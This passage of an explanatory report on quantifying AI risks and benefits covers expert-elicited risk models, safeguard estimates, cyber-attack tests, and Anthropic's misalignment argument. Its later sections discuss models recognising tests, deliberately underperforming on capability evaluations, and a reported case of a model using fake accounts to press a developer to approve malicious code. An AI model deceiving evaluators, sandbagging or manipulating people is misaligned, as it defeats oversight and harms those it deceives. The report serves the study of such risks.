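- It stays unnoticed until it is ready: 50%.
- It does serious damage before the company can recover: 50%.

Multiplying the four gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

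Splitting an attack into narrower stages makes each stage easier to match to a test and shows more precisely where the model helps. But experts who estimate very narrow stages may each have a different attack in mind, and the product of their estimates may then correspond to no attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can sensibly estimate a stage, and they leave a stage whole if there are good data on how it turns out.

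### The baseline

Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline, meaning the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, from past frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and then ask a specialist to review the figures. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single test of one reviewer, and he might have missed a small error.

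Even a correct baseline is hard to check against events. If one attack succeeds in an average year, chance alone will leave about 37% of years with no successes and about 8% with three or more. A rise from 1 to 1.6 a year would therefore take many years of records to detect. Murray and colleagues point out that larger predictions are easier to test. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and nothing visible happens, somebody should re-examine the model.

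### What the model adds

An unreleased model has no record of real attacks, so assessors have to use indirect evidence. They can measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it, or ask specialists to try to make it behave harmfully. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them on the next model. They choose benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them.

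Experts then estimate how the test score relates to an attacker's chance of getting through each stage of the attack. For each stage, the organisers pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They ask the experts, for example, how likely a crime group is to get through the stage if a given task is the hardest its AI model can do reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. Filling in the gaps between the answers gives a curve, which the developer can use to make an estimate for any model that has a score.

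The experts answer under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method in which they discuss their first answers as a group before revising them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. Because a good hacker may never have estimated a probability, Murray and colleagues also provide practice exercises and bring in experienced forecasters to question the experts' reasoning.

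A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant crime, and few people know both. When Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study of a single scenario. To produce estimates at scale, the team experimented with using a language model as the estimator, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

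Murray and colleagues had the language model play five cybersecurity experts and averaged the results. Its estimates agreed closely with those of one of two human groups. When it estimated the same ability from two benchmarks, its answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, which shows consistency but not accuracy. For models that had mastered a benchmark of hacking puzzles, it gave much lower estimates of their usefulness to attackers than the human experts did. A developer that replaced its human panel to save time might get a lower estimate of harm because of the switch.

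In the invented case, the experts conclude that the model would raise the chance of reaching the critical systems from 20% to 32% and leave the other stages unchanged. The overall success rate rises to 0.8%, so gangs succeed 1.6 times a year and the expected loss is $800 million, which is $300 million more than without the model.

This assumes that gangs still make 200 attempts. If better odds attracted enough newcomers to bring the total to 300, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion and the model would have added $700 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

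### What the safeguards prevent

The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and give the most capable version only to customers it has checked. It estimates that these safeguards will stop 70% of the added successes.

| Situation | Success rate | Expected yearly loss | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.50% | $500m | – |
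| With the model, no safeguards | 0.80% | $800m | $300m |
| Safeguards stop 40% of added successes | 0.68% | $680m | $180m |
| Safeguards stop 70% | 0.59% | $590m | $90m |
| Safeguards stop 90% | 0.53% | $530m | $30m |

The added loss comes from the share that gets through. Blocking 90% instead of 70% reduces that share from 30% to 10%, which cuts the added loss by two-thirds.

The 70% probably comes from exercises in which staff or contractors tried to get past the safeguards. Criminals have more time than contractors and share what works, so it makes sense to calculate the loss at 40% as well. The $90 million is also absolute risk, meaning it includes losses caused by gangs that could have got similar help from a rival's model.

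### Stating a range

Suppose the experts are 90% sure that gangs will make between 100 and 400 attempts a year, that the model adds between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points to the success rate, and that an attack costs between $250 million and $1 billion. Multiplying the three lowest values gives an added loss of $25 million a year before safeguards, and multiplying the three highest gives $3.6 billion, which is too wide a range to be much help.

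But all three quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the quantities are independent and each is as likely to be half its central figure as double it, or a third of it as triple it, about 90% of the results fall between $70 million and $1.3 billion. If the quantities tend to rise together, as when an easier attack also attracts more gangs, the range widens towards the original extremes.

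The estimate is even less certain because safeguards might stop anywhere from 40% to 90% of the added successes. The remaining harm ranges from about $7 million to almost $800 million, depending on the combination of assumptions. A developer that reports only "$90 million" therefore claims far more precision than it has.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement. If half the panel thinks the model adds 0.05 percentage points and the other half thinks it adds 0.55, the average is 0.3, which nobody believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the values in each draw from one expert, so both opinions remain visible in the result.

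Murray and colleagues' method deals less well with rare, enormous losses. An average of $500 million per attack could mean that every attack costs about that much, or that 99 attacks cost $100 million each and one costs $40 billion. In the second case, a developer that studied a dozen recent attacks would probably miss the $40 billion one. The researchers warn that their method is likely to underestimate the total in such cases, and they recommend modelling the extremes separately.

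Some specialists prefer to estimate risk in wide bands rather than exact figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that places risk in a band and records the assumptions behind the estimate. The paper drew on a workshop of 22 experts and reports no consensus on the state of the art, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. Malcolm Murray is a co-author, so this finding comes partly from people who want risk modelling to succeed.

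### A catastrophe with no track record

The developer's staff also fear that somebody could use the model to help start a pandemic. With safeguards in place, they estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of this each year, and a million deaths if it happens. That is 100 expected deaths a year, although in 9,999 years out of 10,000 there would be none. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, about 11 times that from the ransom attacks.

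Almost no evidence supports the figure of 1 in 10,000. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the probability, but the limit is loose. If the true chance of an attack on this scale were 1 in 100 a year, the world would still have about a 60% chance of going 50 years without one.

Raising or lowering the pandemic estimate tenfold changes the expected cost to $10 billion or $100 million. The developer should therefore report the pandemic and the ransom attacks on separate lines. From a combined total of $1.09 billion, readers could not tell that the smaller part comes from records and structured estimates while the much larger part is close to a guess.

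### A perfect score in a hacking test

People often confuse what a model can do with how likely it is to cause harm, especially when a test result is striking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published such a result on 1 December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to find out whether a model, by itself, can discover and carry out an attack on a network whose designers planted no way in.

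OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its test runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The AI Security Institute reported in a blog post that both models worked without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

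AI models had been improving quickly at cyberattacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence about this particular network. If the model's true success rate there were 78%, it would have a perfect record only about one time in 20. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a criminal using the public version has to get past first. Thesis9 explains that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company may have staff who respond to alarms.

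In the ransom example, the test mainly measures whether the attacker can reach the critical systems after getting in. If a model made that stage certain, the overall success rate would be 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is far below 100% but five times the baseline. With 200 attempts, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion a year, so the result is worth taking seriously even though it came from a simulation.

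The price may matter as much as the success rate. A gang that could attack a real company for close to $50 per attempt could afford thousands of attempts, and the assumption of 200 a year might be the first to become outdated. Defenders can adapt too. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. If they do, attackers' chance of success at each stage may fall.

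### Paths that nobody listed

The Astra models found ways through Zero Energy that its builders had not designed. People who list paths to harm can miss some in the same way. Jackson and colleagues trace the classical methods to the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers can largely specify in advance how a system might fail. A general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, so no list of its possible failures is ever complete.

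Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't included every path, and for simplicity they make no allowance for unknown ones, though risk modellers sometimes do. They also favour types of attack that have been common in the past, which they think is probably justified when looking only 12 months ahead. That view was reasonable in December 2025, but it looks weaker after a year in which models went from failing most attempts on an easy network to passing every completed attempt on a hard one.

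Leaving out a route to harm can make the estimate much too low. If the hypothetical developer overlooked a second route that added 0.2 percentage points to the success rate, it would miss $200 million of expected loss before safeguards, two-thirds as much as it found on the route it studied.

Some harms don't fit this kind of calculation. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for bias or effects on jobs, which spread through society rather than coming from a single attacker or event. The developer should write "not estimated" beside such harms, because readers will assume a blank means zero.

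### Anthropic's argument from claims to "low"

Nobody has a baseline for a model that secretly works against its maker. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, the section on misalignment instead builds an argument from eight claims. In plain words, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
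3. Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened a catastrophe, Anthropic's protective measures would be likely to deal with it.
6. If the misalignment were hidden and general, they would be only somewhat likely to.
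7. Anthropic has thought through the possible threats well enough.
8. There is a low risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into the models.

Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The argument is that several obstacles stand between a model and a catastrophe. Even a model with hidden, general misalignment would need the skill to act unnoticed and would have to get past the protective measures. A reader who disagrees can say which claim is wrong, which would be much harder if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

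Four lines of evidence support the third claim. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest that hidden, general misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its examination of how it trained these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". None of the four alone shows that it is "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they are independent, but much less so if one fault could weaken several of them. For instance, if models behave well whenever they notice a test, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models become less reassuring.

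Words also leave a lot of room. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The chance that a model has hidden, general misalignment and that the protective measures fail is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. Another reader who takes the words to mean 0.1% and 70% gets 0.03%. The two accept exactly the same claims, yet their answers differ by a factor of about 27. (The chance of an actual catastrophe would be lower in both cases, since not every such model would cause one.)

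The rating "low" has the same problem. Most people would call the invented developer's 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic low, though the pandemic is the largest expected harm in the assessment. A developer that uses verbal ratings should print a range of probabilities beside each one and state which outcome it refers to.

METR, the non-profit evaluator, has criticised how Anthropic supports its ratings, even where it agrees with them. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR did accept the August report's conclusion that this risk was low, despite its doubts about the threshold. A weak argument matters even when the rating is correct, because developers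 tend to reuse their arguments and the next model may be more dangerous.

METR's assessment of the misalignment claims was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who rely only on the report can check whether its conclusion follows from its claims, but they have little way of knowing whether the evidence for those claims is sound.

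### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic acknowledges that models may detect tests. In a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but in October 2026 Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models had realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

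Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is misaligned, and tests it. An aligned model always passes, and a misaligned one that doesn't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. If a misaligned model never recognises the test, a pass should lower the developer's estimate to about 1%. But if it recognises the test 80% of the time, and behaves perfectly when it does, it will pass 82% of the time. A pass should then lower the estimate only to about 8%.

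A model may also score below its true ability on a test of dangerous skills, either deliberately or because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to be the largest source of uncertainty once it is included in the calculation, because it would make all the estimates too low at once, and the errors would not cancel out.

The invented developer can roughly estimate how much the expected harm would change if the model were hiding its ability. Its experts estimated that the model raises the chance of reaching the critical systems to 32%. If the model has been hiding its ability and the true figure is 50%, attacks succeed 1.25% of the time and the model adds $750 million in expected harm before safeguards, not $300 million. Giving that case a 10% chance raises the expected addition to $345 million. The 10% is a guess, but leaving it out would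 mean assuming the chance is zero.

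## Estimating the benefits

The invented developer wants to release its model because it expects customers to find it useful, and its sales team puts the benefit at $5 billion a year. Before anyone sets that figure beside the $90 million expected loss from ransom attacks, the team should be able to answer five questions:

- Who gains? Customers, shareholders and hospital patients are different people, and one group's gain may be another's loss.
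- How much do they gain, in a unit such as hours, dollars or years of life?
- When does the gain arrive, and how long does it last?
- What is the comparison? Without this model, most customers would use a rival's model, or last year's.
- Has the gain already happened, or has somebody only promised it?

### Why benefits need evidence too

An error in estimating either the benefits or the harms of a system can reverse the decision about whether to use it. The ambulance system described earlier had an expected value of +40 lives at a 10% chance of failure, assuming that it saved 100 lives when it worked. If it saved only 30, the expected value would be (0.9 × 30) − (0.1 × 500) = −23 lives. An organisation that requires incident records as evidence of harm, but accepts a demonstration as evidence of benefit, will approve too many systems.

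One argument for a lower standard is that the market already tests benefits. Customers who get nothing from a model stop paying for it, whereas the victims of a ransom attack never chose to be involved. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic disclosed revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and it is hard to believe that all the buyers were mistaken. This is a good reason to spend more of an assessment's budget on harms. But revenue doesn't show how much the buyers gained, or whether they gained it at a competitor's expense. It also leaves out the benefits people get from free versions.

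Lévesque, a law professor, argues that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity but put their financial interests first when the two conflict. If that is even partly true, the people who stand to profit from a release shouldn't be the only ones to estimate its benefits.

Holding benefits and harms to the same standard doesn't have to mean requiring proof. Optimists might also object, rightly, that nobody can foresee what a general-purpose technology will be good for, but some of its harms are unforeseeable too. The developer accepted something close to a guess for the risk of a pandemic, so it can also accept a guess about a future cure, as long as it labels both as guesses.

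### What the frameworks leave out

Developers have little guidance on how to estimate the benefits of advanced AI. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks all describe dangers, and the OECD's six due diligence steps are for finding and dealing with harm. None of them includes a method for measuring benefits.

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development partly because "there are great benefits to AI". Yet none of the five principles he proposes for legislation requires a company to estimate those benefits. The principles cover risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on self-improvement, and the pace of development.

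The missing pieces are fairly basic: a unit, a comparison, a date by which the gain should appear, and somebody to check whether it did. Governments already ask for such checks on railways and computer systems. In the UK, for example, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority's *Assurance of benefits realisation in major projects* (2016) guides departments and the teams that review how they manage a project's benefits. An AI developer could adopt similar checks without waiting for a regulator.

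Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a step in this direction. The company plans to publish one every year. In the foreword, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Anthropic organises the report around five aims, one of which is that "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". That wording is too vague for anyone to tell when the company has met or missed the aim. The specific examples in the foreword are easier to check.

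Two examples of the benefits of AI come from health work in Africa. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

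These gains have already happened, it is clear who uses the results, and the Ebola example includes a comparison. But Anthropic measures the time saved on a report and the problems found with a dashboard. Whether patients benefited depends on what the teams did next, and in Burkina Faso the team is still investigating the gap in births.

### More code, slightly more software

Some of the best evidence on AI's benefits comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current non-adopters may use AI privately.

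The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 30% |

The gain shrinks along the way because people still have to review the code and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, the formula is:

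Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose code and human review both start at 1, giving an output of 1. Doubling the code without adding review raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Any further gain has to come from better reviewing or from AI that takes over the reviewing too.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen, but their total use in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data don't show which.

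The study could miss real benefits. It doesn't measure quality directly, so a release that contains more improvements than before still counts as one release. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it dates from May 2026, and the tools have improved since then. Still, a company that advertises a 180% gain in productivity is quoting a measure of activity. The increase in releases was a sixth as large, and releases benefit people only if someone uses them.

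### 33,000 flaws and 629 patches

In the same foreword, Anthropic says Claude has helped cybersecurity defenders find over 33,000 flaws rated critical or high in severity in popular software. Finding a flaw protects people only if somebody confirms it, fixes it and installs the fix, preferably before an attacker finds it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks most of these stages for open-source software. The November figures below are from that dashboard, and the May figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

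| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by outside security firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had confirmed only 6,009 flaws of any severity by November. The 33,000 must therefore be mostly unconfirmed, unless a great many come from software the dashboard doesn't cover.

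The number of patches is also disputed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck counted 202 flaws as fixed in September, using the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger count had reached only 217 by November, although the dashboard's headline figure was 629. Anthropic keeps some details of a flaw private until a disclosure period ends, which may explain the difference. Depending on the count, maintainers have fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

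The headline count suggests that repairs are catching up with reports, since patches increased more than sixfold between May and November while reports tripled. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable indicator of impact than confirmed flaws, though a slow one, and warns that many users may not have installed them.

Some of the work also wastes maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34 of them. Poireault reports that 19 of the 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. An honest estimate of the benefits would subtract the time volunteers spend on false reports.

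A known but unrepaired flaw can be dangerous because someone else may find it. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline for serious flaws to 30 days in 2027 because AI has made it more likely that others will rediscover the same flaw.

Garrity also notes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the published flaws. That could mean the patches came in time, or that nobody would have used those flaws anyway. If attackers would otherwise have exploited one in 50 of the 629, the patches would have prevented about 13 flaws from being exploited. Even 13 could be worth a great deal, because the published flaws include a critical one in the encryption library wolfSSL that allowed attackers to forge security certificates. But the benefit would depend on a handful of serious cases, and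 a total of 33,000 doesn't show how many there are.

### From a protein to a patient

The public seems to want medical benefits from AI more than any other kind. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. However, promising results in medicine tend to take a long time to produce benefits.

AI models can already help with the first steps. Anthropic reports that Claude has designed new protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many modern medicines do.

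Even a low success rate can be useful at this stage. If, for example, each protein design had an independent 11% chance of binding to its target, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that did. But a protein that binds may still have no useful effect on the disease, or may harm the patient, and most drugs that enter human trials fail.

According to Anthropic, designing a binder is an early step in drug development and typically takes a specialist weeks or months for each target. If developing a drug takes ten years and AI cuts two months from this step, development time falls by less than 2%. The gain would be larger if easier design let researchers attempt targets they would otherwise have ignored. A developer could reasonably record the faster laboratory step as a benefit already achieved and the treatment as a possible future benefit.

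### What the invented release adds

The sales team expects 500,000 programmers at client companies to use the model. In a trial, it saved programmers time at a rate of 100 hours a year each. At $100 an hour, this gives the team's estimate of 500,000 × 100 × $100 = $5 billion.

The trial compared the model with no AI. When the developer repeats it with the best rival model in place of its own, each programmer saves 60 hours. Rival models would therefore provide 60% of the benefit without the release, and the release adds 40 hours per programmer, or $2 billion a year.

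That figure is still uncertain, mainly because of the comparison and because saved hours may not lead to useful work.

| Assumption | Benefit added per year |
|---|---|
| Rival model saves 40 hours | $3bn |
| Rival model saves 60 hours | $2bn |
| Rival model saves 80 hours | $1bn |
| Rival saves 60 hours, but only a sixth of the extra time leads to finished work | $0.33bn |

The one-sixth in the last row is the ratio between releases and commits in the study by Demirer and colleagues. Using it here is crude, since programmers may spend the rest of the saved time on work that never appears as a release, or go home earlier, which is also a benefit. The row mainly shows how much the estimate depends on an assumption that the sales team never stated.

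The $2 billion a year may not last long either. If a rival releases an equally good model after six months, the gain is about $1 billion over those six months and almost nothing afterwards. Client companies get nearly all of it, while some of their programmers may lose work.

The developer also hopes that customers will use the model to fix the flaws that ransom gangs exploit. It doesn't know how many fixes people would install, so it marks this benefit "not estimated" and leaves it out of the total. It should note that the $2 billion excludes what rivals would supply, whereas the $90 million in losses includes harm that rivals' models could have caused, so the two figures need to be put on the same basis before they are compared.

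### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), long known for his warnings about AI, makes the most thorough recent case that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He argues that never building it is not a safe alternative, because everyone now alive would still die.

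In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

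Waiting may make the launch safer, so Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. In his models, it is worth waiting as long as the improvement in the odds outweighs the deaths that occur while waiting. For example, suppose the risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. If people have an average of 40 years left and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year, so the gain and the loss cancel out. At a starting risk of 50%, waiting is clearly better, and at 5% it is worse.

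For most of the settings he tried, the best delay was no more than a few years. He favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, since researchers can learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. Old or ill people should want an earlier launch than young, healthy people. He also argues that badly designed pauses can backfire, for instance by shifting the work to less careful developers.

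The constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, not 2.5%. Using 0.8% lowers the break-even risk in the example from about 20% to about 7%.

The larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He acknowledges that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this restriction reckless. He adds that most people would refuse such a gamble on superintelligence if asked, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds it.

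Other models give far lower limits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, accepting a risk of a few percent can be rational for humanity. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a parent can slow science by a year to spare a child and grandchild one extra year of exposure to dangerous technology. Slowing science is worthwhile only if that extra year carries an added risk of death above about 0.2%. The gap between 0.2% and 97% comes largely from the assumed benefit, which is one year of ordinary scientific progress in one case and more than 1,300 extra years of life in the other. The assumed benefit therefore needs its own evidence.

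The best reply to the argument that delay forgoes benefits is that most of those benefits still arrive later, while some harms are permanent. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, postponing it by a year means 100,000 more deaths, but everyone who falls ill later can still have it. Extinction would mean losing those later lives as well. The reply does not help people who die before the treatment arrives, and it is weaker if waiting brings dangers of its own. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk of catastrophe if AI is a large part of that risk, and to increase it if other threats, which AI could help to prevent, are larger.

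A company still cannot claim that 170,000 lives are lost for every day it holds back a model. Its rivals carry on working, and Bostrom himself doubts that systems short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then time to reach people. The company would have to estimate how far its own delay sets back treatment. If a month's delay postponed medical progress by one day, and that progress would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, 17,000 lives would be lost. That is far too many to ignore, but the company would need to support both assumptions.

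The hypothetical model writes software, so the costs of delaying it are smaller and easier to estimate. A three-month delay would lose a quarter of its $2 billion annual benefit, or $500 million. If a rival will match the model six months from now whatever the developer does, that delay would lose half of the total benefit the release would add.

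## Weighing benefits against harms

The invented developer estimates that customers would gain $5 billion a year from the model, compared with having no AI. The expected losses are $90 million a year from ransom attacks and $1 billion from a pandemic, or $1.09 billion in total. The gains and losses can be fairly compared because both include what people could get from rival models anyway. The developer will report the two losses separately, but it has to add them up to judge the whole release.

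Whether $5 billion is enough depends on the rule the company applies. Regulators, engineers and AI researchers use several rules, and they give different answers for this release.

### Positive expected value

The simplest rule is to go ahead whenever expected benefits exceed expected harms. Here the expected benefits are 4.6 times the expected harms, a difference of $3.91 billion a year.

This rule is attractive partly because it counts the people who lose from a refusal as well as those who lose from a release. A society that accepts every project with a positive expected value will also usually end up better off than one that rejects some, because the gains outweigh the losses over many projects. But this holds only if the society survives its losses, since no later gain can make up for extinction.

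Anthropic says it aims for something close to this rule. Each of its risk reports must include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its policy doesn't specify how large the benefits must be.

For the invented release, the result depends heavily on the chance of a pandemic:

| Yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected harm | Benefits ÷ harms | Net value per year |
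|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10bn | 50 | +$4.90bn |
| 1 in 10,000 (the developer's estimate) | $1.09bn | 4.6 | +$3.91bn |
| 1 in 2,000 | $5.09bn | 0.98 | −$0.09bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10.09bn | 0.50 | −$5.09bn |

The release would fail if the probability of a catastrophe that killed a million people were above about 1 in 2,000. At $10 million each, those deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, and ($5bn − $0.09bn) ÷ $10 trillion is about 0.049%. This threshold is only five times the developer's estimate, which has almost no evidence behind it. The release would also fail if only a sixth of the time saved led to finished work, because the benefits would then be about $830 million.

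*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms poorly. In the table, any benefit or harm the developer marked "not estimated" counts as zero.

### Fixed limits on risk

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an organisation does not accept an activity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several arguments for having one. A company that sets its threshold in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. If it uses the same unit for every danger, such as expected deaths, it can also divide its safety budget sensibly between them. Engineers remain free to choose how to bring the risk below the threshold.

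Nuclear regulators already set numerical limits on risk. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American operators must show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one.

The invented release would easily meet a common limit on the risk to each person, but it would far exceed the limits on accidents that kill many people at once. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that an activity kills any particular person. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million of the world's eight billion people gives each person a yearly risk of about one in 80 million. Regulators often set a separate threshold for accidents with many deaths. Koessler and colleagues report that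 the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The release would be unacceptable under even the most lenient of these thresholds, since its chance of disaster is 100 times higher and the death toll would be 1,000 times larger.

Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter still about large accidents. They accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 10 deaths but only a 1 in 10 million chance of 100 deaths, so the limit falls a hundredfold when the deaths rise tenfold. If the developer extended this formula to a million deaths, the yearly limit would be 1 in a quadrillion, and nobody could show that a general-purpose model met it.

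Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries. Doing the same for AI would make little sense if the result were to forbid everything. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own analysis of costs and benefits. They describe how shipping regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, measuring aviation's benefits by company revenue. The same method might undervalue AI, because a scientific advance can be worth far more than anyone pays for it.

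AI companies have mostly avoided the problem by setting capability thresholds. METR (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be for the risk to be unacceptable.

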